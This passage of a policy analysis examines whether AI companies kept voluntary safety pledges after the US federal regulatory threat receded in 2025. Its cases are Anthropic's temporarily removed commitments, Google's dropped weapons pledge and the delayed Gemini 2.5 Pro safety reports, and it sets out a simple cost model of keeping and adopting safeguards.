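# What happened to voluntary AI safeguards after the US federal regulatory threat receded in 2025

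## The federal threat, its withdrawal in 2025, and what each explanation predicts

In 2023 and 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models adopted safety measures that no US law required. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish reports on the findings, and hold back models they could not make safe. A voluntary safeguard is a safety measure, or a public promise of one, that no law required when the company adopted it. Over the same two years, President Joe Biden's administration moved slowly towards binding rules. President Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, revoked Biden's main order on AI the same day, and set the federal government against new AI regulation.

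That sequence gives a rough natural test of why the companies adopted safeguards. A regulatory threat is the prospect, as companies see it, that government will impose binding rules if they do not act themselves. If the threat produced the safeguards, they should have weakened once it receded, whereas they should have lasted if the companies wanted them anyway. Both predictions need adjusting because keeping a safeguard is easier to justify than adopting one, and because rivals, customers and other governments kept putting pressure on the companies throughout.

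### What companies had promised by the end of 2024

The White House commitments are eight promises that AI companies made to the Biden administration. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the signatories in three waves: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2023; Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI in September 2023; and Apple in July 2024.

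In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promised to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, meaning attack them to find flaws and dangerous abilities. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard their unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and reward outsiders who report weaknesses. They would build tools that mark AI-generated audio and images, do research on societal risks, and develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer. Finally, they promised to publish a safety report with every significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests run on it. AI companies call this report a model card or system card.

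Some of these promises cost much more to keep than others. Many of the companies were already doing research on societal risks and cancer detection. Securing model weights against insiders, or paying independent experts to attack a model before each launch, costs money and can take time. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute, a Washington think tank, told the news site FedScoop that the promises were broad and not "game-changing commitments". Wang and colleagues point out that the White House also created no mechanism to check what companies did or to tell the public about it.

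The pledges cover less than the list suggests. In July 2023, those that mention particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. By September, the White House had revised them to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The revised version includes new models from a company that is catching up with its rivals, but it still excludes smaller or cheaper models that fall short of the company's existing flagship, however widely people use them.

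The companies stated that they intended the pledges to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the document describes the pledges as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Read literally, this means the pledges last longer if the government abandons regulation, because the event that would end them never happens. But the pledges can also be read as one side of a bargain, a temporary measure until laws were passed, in which case a company might see little reason to keep them once no laws were expected. The administration had encouraged the second reading by promising in its announcement, which Wang and colleagues quote, to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and to "take decisive action to keep Americans safe".

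The British and South Korean governments announced the other large set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (or Seoul commitments), at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names sixteen companies, including most of the leading US developers, China's Zhipu.ai, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Elon Musk's xAI, which had never publicly joined the White House list.

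The signatories reaffirmed almost all of the White House promises and added a more demanding one. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. It must set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduces it. Most companies have used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help in building a biological weapon, that call for stronger safeguards. The Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk or on the setting in which people use the model.

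In the extreme, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which is a pause pledge. The commitments also let the companies' approaches "evolve", provided that they publish the changes and the reasons for them. A company that rewrites its framework and explains why has therefore not broken the Seoul commitments on their face, even if the new version is weaker.

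Most signatories had not written a framework before. When the evaluation group METR wrote *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2024, after the Seoul summit, it found three developers with detailed public commitments, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR noted that all three sets of commitments already included conditions for halting development and deployment.

Several people close to the Seoul announcement saw it as a step towards law. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, wrote in the press release that the promises would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio expected other regulatory measures to accompany them. Company executives emphasised other things. Brad Smith of Microsoft traced his company's work on responsible AI back to 2016, years before anyone in Washington was proposing rules for such models.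 This is some evidence of motives unrelated to the threat, though it is the company's own account in a celebratory press release. Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science, and Nick Clegg of Meta looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives".

### What the government required, and what it only hinted at

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. For AI developers, the part with legal force was section 4.2, which used the Defense Production Act. The Mercatus Center, a research centre sceptical of the order, describes the act as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The act lets the government demand information from industry.

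Section 4.2 required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, the physical and digital security around the training process and model weights, and the results of red-teaming. These were large, broadly trained models that were highly capable, or could easily be modified to become highly capable, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise technical definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

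Section 4.2 imposed a duty to report. It did not require a company to reach any particular test result or to hold back a model that did badly. Before the government issued its own testing guidance, a company had to hand over the results of any relevant tests it had already run, but it could choose whether to test for biological-weapons risk at all.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security conducted a one-off mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September 2024 it proposed a standing rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have to give quarterly notice of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the following six months, then answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and said the computing threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models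 in use". It estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or roughly 330 hours each if 15 companies reported, which is a small burden for firms with thousands of staff.

The larger threat was that binding rules might follow. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary guidelines for developing and red-teaming AI systems, with the aim of "promoting consensus industry standards". Under section 4.3 of his order, officials were also to put the agency's AI risk guidance into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and finance, and then take steps to mandate those guidelines "through regulatory or other appropriate action". This would have bound the users of AI in those sectors rather than its developers, but it showed how voluntary guidance could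 become binding, and a company could reasonably wonder whether the same would happen with frontier models. Biden also ordered Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

The federal threat at the end of 2024 was modest compared with the amount of public argument about AI regulation. The government had one reporting duty in force through a survey, a proposed rule with comments due by October, and a collection of guidelines. Congress was still debating a general AI law and had not passed one. Companies mostly had reason to fear, or prepare for, a further stage of regulation that had not yet arrived. This makes it harder to judge the threat's influence from what happened after its withdrawal, because removing a small threat should have small effects even if the threat mattered exactly as its advocates supposed.

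### The withdrawal, and who saw it coming

Trump won the November 2024 presidential election after promising to rescind the order, and he did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as item (ggg) of 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The proposed rules and the duty to submit safety test results ended that day. Caitlin Andrews, reporting for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers, noted that most of the reports and recommendations the order required were complete and would probably stay in place.

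Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order directed his advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. It also called for an action plan within 180 days.

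The Trump administration released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The law firm MBHB's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) counts over 90 federal policy actions in it. One section, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The administration told agencies to identify and repeal regulations that could hinder AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan* (2025). McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) cautions that the plan's goals are nonbinding, so it changed expectations more than law.

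Neither January order mentions the companies' own pledges, and Wang and colleagues observe that the revocation left the White House commitments standing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) still treats voluntary laboratory commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which includes steps towards overriding conflicting state AI laws (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). In 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but the oversight of frontier models that it sets up is voluntary and stops short of licensing (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The federal threat was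 therefore weakest from early 2025 into 2026.

The companies had at least ten weeks' notice of the repeal, and in practice longer, because Trump had campaigned on it. A company that gave him an even chance of winning in the summer of 2024 would already have taken the threat less seriously. Comparing company behaviour just before and just after 20 January 2025 therefore probably understates any effect of the change, because companies could have started adjusting earlier.

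Between the election and the inauguration, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories of the White House commitments whether they would stick to them. In the resulting article, *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia's spokesperson said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about working with the new administration or about responsible AI. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article contains no answer from the other seven. Silence before a change of government is weak evidence of intent, since a company has good reason not to publicly back the outgoing president's programme, whatever it plans to do.

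Outside observers disagreed about what would follow. Nicol Turner Lee, director of the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, expected "less federal pressure for AI companies to act in the public interest" and thought that compliance and safety would lose priority. Trivedi predicted more narrowly that companies would face much less pressure to be open about their training data, their models and the risks downstream. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP was less pessimistic. He thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas the pledges covered, because the underlying standards were not changing very dramatically.

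After the revocation, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who helped write the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told the IAPP that he expected companies to feel emboldened to pause the adoption of safety measures and perhaps to resist working with government safety institutes. He added that the industry had long argued it could adopt good practice without being forced, and that the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment" on that claim.

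These forecasts could all prove right, despite appearing to conflict, because they mainly address different things. Turner Lee and Venkatasubramanian spoke mainly about effort and new measures, Trivedi about disclosure, and Zweifel-Keegan about continued investment in work already under way.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

After January 2025, a company may have weakened or dropped a safeguard (retreat), kept it (persistence), or introduced it for the first time (new adoption).

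The first explanation is that companies adopted safeguards for their own reasons, because their leaders and staff feared the risks or because customers, investors and recruits valued the precautions. The second, which credits the government, is anticipatory compliance, in which a company adopts a measure early to forestall, shape or prepare for rules it expects. A company trying to forestall a law wants its voluntary measure to make the law look unnecessary, while one trying to shape a law wants its own practice to become the template and may welcome the law when it comes. IBM's reply to FedScoop fits the wish to shape rules, since the company said it would keep advocating policy with robust protections for individuals but without "mandatory third-party audits". The third explanation is competition. Safeguards take time and money, so a company keeps them while rivals carry similar burdens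 and drops them when rivals do not. A clear sign of this is a competitor clause, which lets a company change its safeguards according to what rival developers do.

| Explanation | Retreat | Persistence | New adoption | Cheap and costly safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company motives | Rare, and for reasons unconnected with Washington, such as new evidence about a risk | Common, even where nobody outside can check | Continues, and grows as models become more dangerous | Both kinds last, as long as the company still believes in the danger |
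| Regulatory threat | Begins around the election and the revocation, at many companies at once | Mostly where upkeep is cheap or another government still demands the measure | Slows sharply | Costly ones go first |
| Competition | Follows rivals' releases and a tighter race, whatever Washington does | Where rivals keep theirs or customers pay for it | Comes in clusters, once a leading rival has moved | Ones that delay a release go first |

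The threat and competition accounts in the last two rows both predict that companies will drop expensive safeguards and keep cheap ones, so cost does not distinguish between them. Timing and the reasons companies give are more helpful, though a company has an obvious interest in citing its rivals rather than admitting that it acted only to keep regulators away.

The two pressures also interact. A company that expects a binding rule for all developers can keep an expensive safeguard for a while, because its rivals would soon have to adopt it too. Once the company no longer expects the rule, the same safeguard becomes a lasting disadvantage. Some of what looks like the effect of competition after 2025 may therefore be an indirect effect of the withdrawal, and counting retreats cannot cleanly separate the two.

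All three accounts share the problem that nobody observed what the companies would have done without the pledges. Google published a progress update in 2023 and Salesforce published one in the autumn of 2024. FedScoop took these updates as some evidence that the pledges had at least pushed companies towards openness, but it also noted that the firms would probably have pursued many of the promised activities anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report within six months on what they did for each promise, partly to reveal whether they changed their behaviour. The White House did not ask for such reports in 2023.

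### An invented example of adopting and keeping

A small model makes the difficulty exact. The numbers in it are invented and stand for no real company.

Suppose a safeguard brings the company a private benefit b, in reputation, customers or its own peace of mind. It costs c to run and F to set up. The company puts the chance of regulation at p, and by acting early it avoids a loss L if regulation comes, for instance a rushed and expensive overhaul. The company adopts the safeguard if

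b + pL ≥ c + F

and, once it has paid to set the safeguard up, keeps it if

b + pL ≥ c.

The set-up cost F appears only in the first condition, because the company cannot get that money back by quitting.

If L is 20 and p falls from 0.2 to 0.05 when the government changes, the threat term pL falls from 4 to 1.

Safeguard A has b = 5, c = 4 and F = 3. Under the old government, the company compares 5 + 4 = 9 with 4 + 3 = 7 and adopts the safeguard. Under the new one, it compares 5 + 1 = 6 with the running cost of 4 and keeps it. A company first considering A under the new government would compare 6 with 7 and decline.

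Safeguard B has b = 3, c = 5 and F = 1. The company first compares 3 + 4 = 7 with 5 + 1 = 6 and adopts B. After the change, it compares 3 + 1 = 4 with 5 and drops B.

The company adopted A because of the threat, since A's benefit of 5 would not otherwise have covered its full cost of 7. It would keep A even if p fell to zero, because the benefit still exceeds the 4 it costs to keep. Persistence alone therefore does not show that the threat was irrelevant, though an observer who saw only the outcomes would wrongly conclude that the threat explained B and had nothing to do with A. Economists call this pattern, in which an effect outlasts its cause, hysteresis.

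In general, the company adopts the safeguard when p is at least (c + F − b)/L and drops it only when p falls below (c − b)/L. The gap between these thresholds is F/L, which is 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B. The more a safeguard costs to set up relative to the loss at stake, the further the threat can recede before the company drops it. A company that has hired a testing team and built its release schedule around the team's work has paid a large F, and it may keep testing because that money is already spent.

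A company's decision to drop a safeguard is also ambiguous evidence, because competition alone can cause it. If p stays at 0.2, so that the threat never recedes, but a rival's faster releases raise the running cost of B from 5 to 8, the company compares 3 + 4 = 7 with 8 and drops B. Competition enters the model mostly through c, since a delay that costs little in a slow market can cost a great deal in a fast one.

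For public promises, the calculation needs one more term. A company that openly abandons a pledge faces bad press and anger from its own staff. If that penalty is worth 2, B survives the change of government, because 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 exceeds 5. The company can avoid the penalty, though, by weakening a promise without announcing it, interpreting it loosely, or delaying a report by a few weeks. Under every explanation except the first, companies are therefore more likely to weaken promises quietly than to abandon them openly.

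New adoption is the more informative outcome, because a company adopting safeguards for the first time must also cover the set-up cost. With p at 0.05, a first-time adopter must have a b of at least c + F − 1, so its private benefit nearly covers the full cost. This inference can fail in two ways. First, p counts every government that could bind the company, so if a state legislature or the European Union adds 0.15, the total is back at 0.2, where it was before the federal withdrawal. Second, b can rise for reasons outside the model, such as a company growing more afraid of its AI system as the system becomes able to do real damage.

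Frameworks published to meet the Seoul deadline do not fit neatly into one category. In May 2024 the signatories promised to publish their frameworks by the summit in France, which took place three weeks after the revocation. A company that published its first framework in February 2025 was therefore introducing a new document but also keeping an earlier promise, and it risked embarrassment if it missed the deadline. The official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also shows that the UK government added further organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, though they may have agreed earlier.

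In the model, keeping a safeguard is good evidence of a company's own motives when the safeguard is expensive to run and was cheap to start. A company that keeps A under the new government shows only that b is at least 3, well short of the 7 that would have justified adopting it without any threat. If a safeguard instead costs 10 a year to run and 1 to set up, a company that keeps it shows that b is at least 9, close to the 11 that would have justified adopting it without a threat.

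A pause pledge costs almost nothing to write and could be very expensive to honour, but that expense arises only when a model reaches the threshold. Until then c is close to zero, so a company can keep the pledge on its website for years without giving anyone a reason to believe it.

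## Pledges removed from company websites in early 2025

Within about six weeks of Trump revoking Biden's order, two companies removed promises from their websites without announcing what they had removed. On 4 February 2025, Google rewrote its AI Principles and dropped a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons. Around the end of that month, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped the White House commitments from a page where it tracked its promises.

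Leaving a promise on a website is almost no burden, so a weaker federal threat gives a company no reason to delete one, even though both removals look like the quiet weakening one would expect after the threat receded. Either the company wants the text gone, perhaps because it annoys a new government or interferes with business, or somebody deleted it by mistake. A company that deletes a promise may still act as it did before.

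### Anthropic's list of commitments

Anthropic started the page while Biden was still president. At the time it covered 72 promises from the previous 16 months, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*. On 27 February 2025 the company launched a larger site, the Transparency Hub. In the launch post, Anthropic (2025) presented the hub as a "unified framework" for handling the many documentation requirements that voluntary commitments and transparency schemes had created. It also gave a wider reason for openness, that "regulatory frameworks continue to evolve", so the company still had regulators partly in mind.

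The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, soon noticed that the White House commitments had gone from Anthropic's website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), published on 6 March, summarises the group's posts on X. The missing commitments included promises to share information about AI risks across the industry and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic left its promises on AI-generated image-based sexual abuse on the site. Those came from a separate set of White House commitments in 2024.

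Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the Midas Project's thread that "This isn't a change in substance". He added that the company was working on a fix and that "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments". People of Color in Tech reasonably took him to mean that the removal was unintentional, though the remarks it quotes do not explain how the text disappeared.

Anthropic later restored the commitments, though the exact date is unclear. The version of its hub updated on 28 August 2025 lists eight sets of voluntary commitments, including the 2023 White House set and the image-based sexual abuse set (Anthropic, 2025). An archived copy has the same list but gives 19 November 2024 as its "last updated" date (Anthropic, 2024). Some of the copy's text must be later than that, because it mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February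 2025, and its title uses the hub's new name. The copy therefore most likely shows the page after Anthropic restored the commitments, though it could date from a few days before the company deleted them. Either way, anyone relying on the company's date would have concluded that the page had not changed since November, which is a good argument for having outsiders keep their own copies.

The restored 2023 White House commitments have a smaller role than their place on the list suggests. In each section of the August hub, Anthropic names the commitments that its practices are meant to meet. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the Seoul commitments and others appear repeatedly, but the White House commitments appear only in the closing list. The archived copy follows the same pattern. This fits the company's complaint about overlapping requirements, since the Seoul signatories had reaffirmed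 almost everything in the White House text.

Anthropic's August hub describes internal and external red-teaming, private bug bounty programmes, controls on access to its models, and membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information. It also mentions research on discriminatory model outputs. So the company still claimed to do the two things the Midas Project had singled out. This is only the company's own account, and it cannot show whether the amount of work rose or fell.

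Independent evidence does not settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues scored Anthropic and the other signatories on how well they had kept the White House commitments, but they used only material gathered by 31 December 2024, two months before the deletion. Scoring the companies again later would only partly help, because the method counts only what companies publish. A company's score would fall if it deleted its documents and changed nothing else, but might not fall if it kept its documents and cut its safety staff. Wang and colleagues also note that, apart from the promise to publish safety reports, the companies never agreed to make their compliance public. Taking down the list therefore did not itself break any of the commitments.

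In the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers, Anthropic answered several questions about risk management by sending readers to the hub's page on voluntary commitments, so an edit to that page also changes what the company has told an international body. The White House text is now on an archived copy of the Biden administration's website, which makes a company's own list one of the few places where the promise still looks current.

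A smaller edit may matter more in practice. In the archived copy, Anthropic promises a model card or an addendum "with each new model release". By August the promise covered "each new model family release", which would let the company publish less when it adds a model to an existing family. The archived copy also has a line limiting model cards to new families, so the edit may only have removed a contradiction. But it affects documents Anthropic has to produce, and anyone checking only which sets of commitments were listed would have missed it.

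### Google's list of uses it would not pursue

Google's list dates from June 2018, more than five years before Biden's order. Google had built AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. According to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018), thousands of employees signed a petition against the partnership in April, and dozens resigned the following month. When Google published its principles, it called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

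Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", the company ruled out four kinds of technology. It did not rule out all defence work, and said it would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

The list was still on Google's site in January 2025, with a note that "this list may evolve". Google replaced it on 4 February. The accompanying blog post, *Responsible AI*, by James Manyika and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, set out three new tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Parts of the old list survive in more general language.

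| What Google ruled out in 2018 | Nearest wording from February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google will assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" |
| Weapons and other technologies mainly meant to cause or directly facilitate injury to people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent, apart from the general reference to human rights |
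| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Work will "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

The first item on the old list already weighed benefits against risks, and Google now applies that test to everything. The old weapons item ruled out any product whose main purpose was to injure people, whatever the benefits. Under the new text, a weapons project that complies with international law can go ahead if Google judges that the benefits are large enough. Google also promises "appropriate human oversight" in the new principles, which limits how it builds a system but doesn't rule out any category of product.

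Google will also consider whether a job needs custom research or relies on widely available general-purpose technology. The 2018 principles included a similar consideration. The distinction matters for defence customers because a military that buys ordinary cloud services and a standard AI model is buying general-purpose technology, even if it uses them for something Google would once have refused to build.

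Manyika and Hassabis gave two main reasons for the update. The first was that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that bodies such as the G7 had produced shared standards for it since 2018. The second was a "global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they argued democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The first reason explains why Google might want new principles, but only the second has much to do with weapons.

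Google gave both reasons without acknowledging that it had removed the list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the deletion in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, based on screenshots of the old page. When the news agency AFP asked about it, a spokesperson referred to the blog post, which did not mention the old promises, according to Fortune (2025). Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained of the same omission in a letter to Google that his office published. The letter describes the passage in the post that comes closest to addressing the subject as vague.

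In its 2026 responsibility report, Google (2026) says the principles it "updated last year" still guide its work, and gives much the same reason as before for updating them.

Google's text changed more than Anthropic's, and the change appears to be permanent, but here too the text alone proves little about practice. Manyika and Hassabis did not name any project that Google had turned down under the old list or now planned to accept. The deletion does permit a change in practice. It also means that employees who object to a weapons project can no longer point to a published rule against it, as they could in 2024, and have to argue about the balance of benefits and risks instead.

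### Political pressure, housekeeping or defence work

The timing makes these deletions look like the clearest sign that companies were adjusting to the new government. Google acted 15 days after the inauguration, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended. Anthropic's commitments, including a promise on discrimination, disappeared a few weeks later, at a time when Trump wanted AI "free from ideological bias". People of Color in Tech grouped the deletion with tech companies' removal of diversity language from their websites.

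Anthropic's removal doesn't look to me like a political purge. The company kept a second set of promises to the Biden White House, although a pledge against sexual abuse images was unlikely to offend the new administration. Clark then publicly reaffirmed the 2023 commitments by name, which would be odd if the aim was to please Trump. Anthropic also later had an open dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

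Anthropic may have lost the section by accident while redesigning the site, since people can easily drop a section when reorganising a long page of overlapping promises. That does not explain why this section was lost, and Anthropic began repairing the page only after the Midas Project had exposed the gap. A company that had deleted the text deliberately might have done the same. An accident still seems more likely, mainly because Anthropic had so little to gain from the deletion.

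A commercial motive explains Google's change better than housekeeping does. Google rewrote its principles deliberately, gave strategic reasons and kept the new version. The old list closed off part of the defence market, so it had a commercial cost that Anthropic's page did not. Google's interest in that market also predated the second Trump administration. Markey's letter cites a November 2021 *Wired* article headlined "3 Years After the Project Maven Uproar, Google Cozies to the Pentagon".

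The commercial and political motives are hard to separate because the government both buys from Google and puts political pressure on it. An administration keen on American AI dominance may have made defence work more attractive and the bad press from dropping the pledge easier to bear. Google announced its annual responsibility report in the same post, which gave it a routine occasion to change its principles, but it had published such reports since 2019 without dropping the list. Defence work probably explains what Google removed, and the change of government may explain why it did so in February 2025.

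Neither case provides much evidence about the regulatory threat. Biden's order required reports on powerful models, and a company could have complied fully while building weapons or listing no voluntary commitments. Google adopted its list under pressure from staff who objected to its work for the federal government. Since fear of federal rules did not produce that pledge, the loss of that fear cannot be the main reason Google dropped it. In the terms of the earlier model, it is more likely that the private benefit b had fallen as the memory of the staff revolt faded, or that the running cost c had risen with the value of the contracts Google was giving up.

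The two cases do show how outside tracking can affect a company's decision. In the earlier invented example, the company kept safeguard B only because openly abandoning it carried a penalty of 2. If the company could instead drop it quietly and expected outsiders to notice with probability q, the expected penalty would be 2q. The company would then compare 3 + 1 + 2q with the running cost of 5 and keep the safeguard only if q were at least 0.5. A group like the Midas Project raises q without help from the federal government.

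The two companies responded very differently to being noticed, however. Anthropic could restore its list with a simple edit. Google kept its new text despite news coverage and a senator's letter soon after the change, because restoring the old text would have meant giving up the freedom to take work it had ruled out.

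## Safety reports published late or not at all in 2025

To publish a safety report, a company has to run tests, write up the results and clear them for publication, usually in the same weeks as a product launch. If the fading federal threat weakened any of the 2023 promises, the effect could well show here. In early 2025, Google and OpenAI each launched a major system and published its first safety report about three weeks later. OpenAI then launched another model with no report at all. TIME reported that xAI had published none for its newest model by late August. These gaps are evidence of retreat only if the companies had been quicker before, and OpenAI had taken about three months to publish one report in 2024.

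### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from release to full report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, labelled "Experimental", and claimed that it beat rival models on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Anyone could use the model for free from that day, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, an account by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. TIME dates the rollout to all of Google's hundreds of millions of free users to a few days before 3 April. Google had published nothing about safety tests by then.

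When the business magazine Fortune asked why the safety report was missing, a Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the report had to wait because the model was an "experimental" release, which Google would put out in a limited way and improve with users' feedback. She said Google would publish the report when the model went into full production.

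Google published its first report on the model, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April, 22 days after release. It has seven pages plus a cover, and about two of them deal with safety. Google gave results for five automated tests, each as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model's text answers broke Google's content rules less often, by 3.6 percentage points. Google said it had tested for dangerous capabilities but did not include the results. It mentioned evaluators from outside the model's development team, but none from outside the company. It said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and that it would publish one full technical report for each model family.

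Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". He guessed that results were missing either because Google had not finished its safety tests by mid-April, or because it had finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding results until every user had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He also feared that publishing one report per model family would leave out fine-tuned versions, which get extra training for a narrower job such as coding and can behave very differently from the original model.

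On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. TIME reports that it contained specific evaluations and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, gives results that were missing from the first version. Google measures its models against capability thresholds it calls "critical capability levels", and sets an alert well below each one so that it has time to react. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it did reach the alert for the first level of help to cyberattackers, so Google planned to test more often and speed up its protections. On one set of autonomous hacking challenges, the March model solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones.

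A change in wording between the two versions of the model card bears on Bankston's first guess. In April, Google wrote that its evaluations, including the dangerous-capability tests, "were held prior to release". The May version drops that phrase, gives the dangerous-capability tests their own section, and explains that results from Gemini 2.0 had already made Google confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google may therefore have cleared 2.5 partly on the results from 2.0 and finished testing 2.5 itself later. Its framework allows this because Google sets its alerts low enough that it assumes no new model will jump past a critical level between rounds of tests. Google may also have changed the wording simply because the May card covers two versions of the model with different release dates.

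Google also left out its outside testers' results on chemical-weapons risk. It ran no open-ended expert assessments of that risk itself and pointed out that its external testers covered chemistry, but it chose to "report solely on internal evaluations" in that part of the card.

A longer technical report seems to have followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). PauseAI found that no report up to June named the outside testers or said whether any government was among them.

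### What the promises required

Google had promised the White House that its safety reports would include the results of adversarial testing and, as far as it could responsibly disclose them, results on dangerous capabilities. Under the Seoul commitments, it had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". It had also promised to be open about how it did this, unless that would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part.

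These passages set no deadline for a report, so a company that publishes a month after launch has met their literal terms. Few people who heard the promise in 2023 would have understood it that way, because a report is most useful when people are deciding whether to rely on a model. Google could have written a delay of a month or two into the pledge if it had wanted one.

There is a case for some delay. A report due on launch day gives safety staff a reason to rush, and Google's figures show that early results can change. In April the company reported that its March model had gained 12.6 points over Gemini 1.5 Pro in following instructions safely. In May, after revising the tests, it reported a gain of 4.3 points for the same model. The reported improvement in text safety rose from 3.6 points to 7.0. A fixed deadline, such as 30 days after launch, would give staff time to check the results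 and give outsiders a date to hold the company to.

The April card's content fell short of the White House wording. That wording allowed Google to withhold dangerous-capability results that were irresponsible to disclose, but Google published the results 12 days later, so this exception cannot explain why the card omitted them.

The Seoul promise about outsiders requires less than many critics assume. The words "as appropriate" and "if at all" mean that a company may test without any government's help, provided that it explains this. Google did not explain, and when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's model-testing body, or its US counterpart had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company did not answer the question in its statement. It answered in late August, 157 days after the model's release, after 60 parliamentarians had publicly asked the same question.

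### The lawmakers' letter and Google's answer

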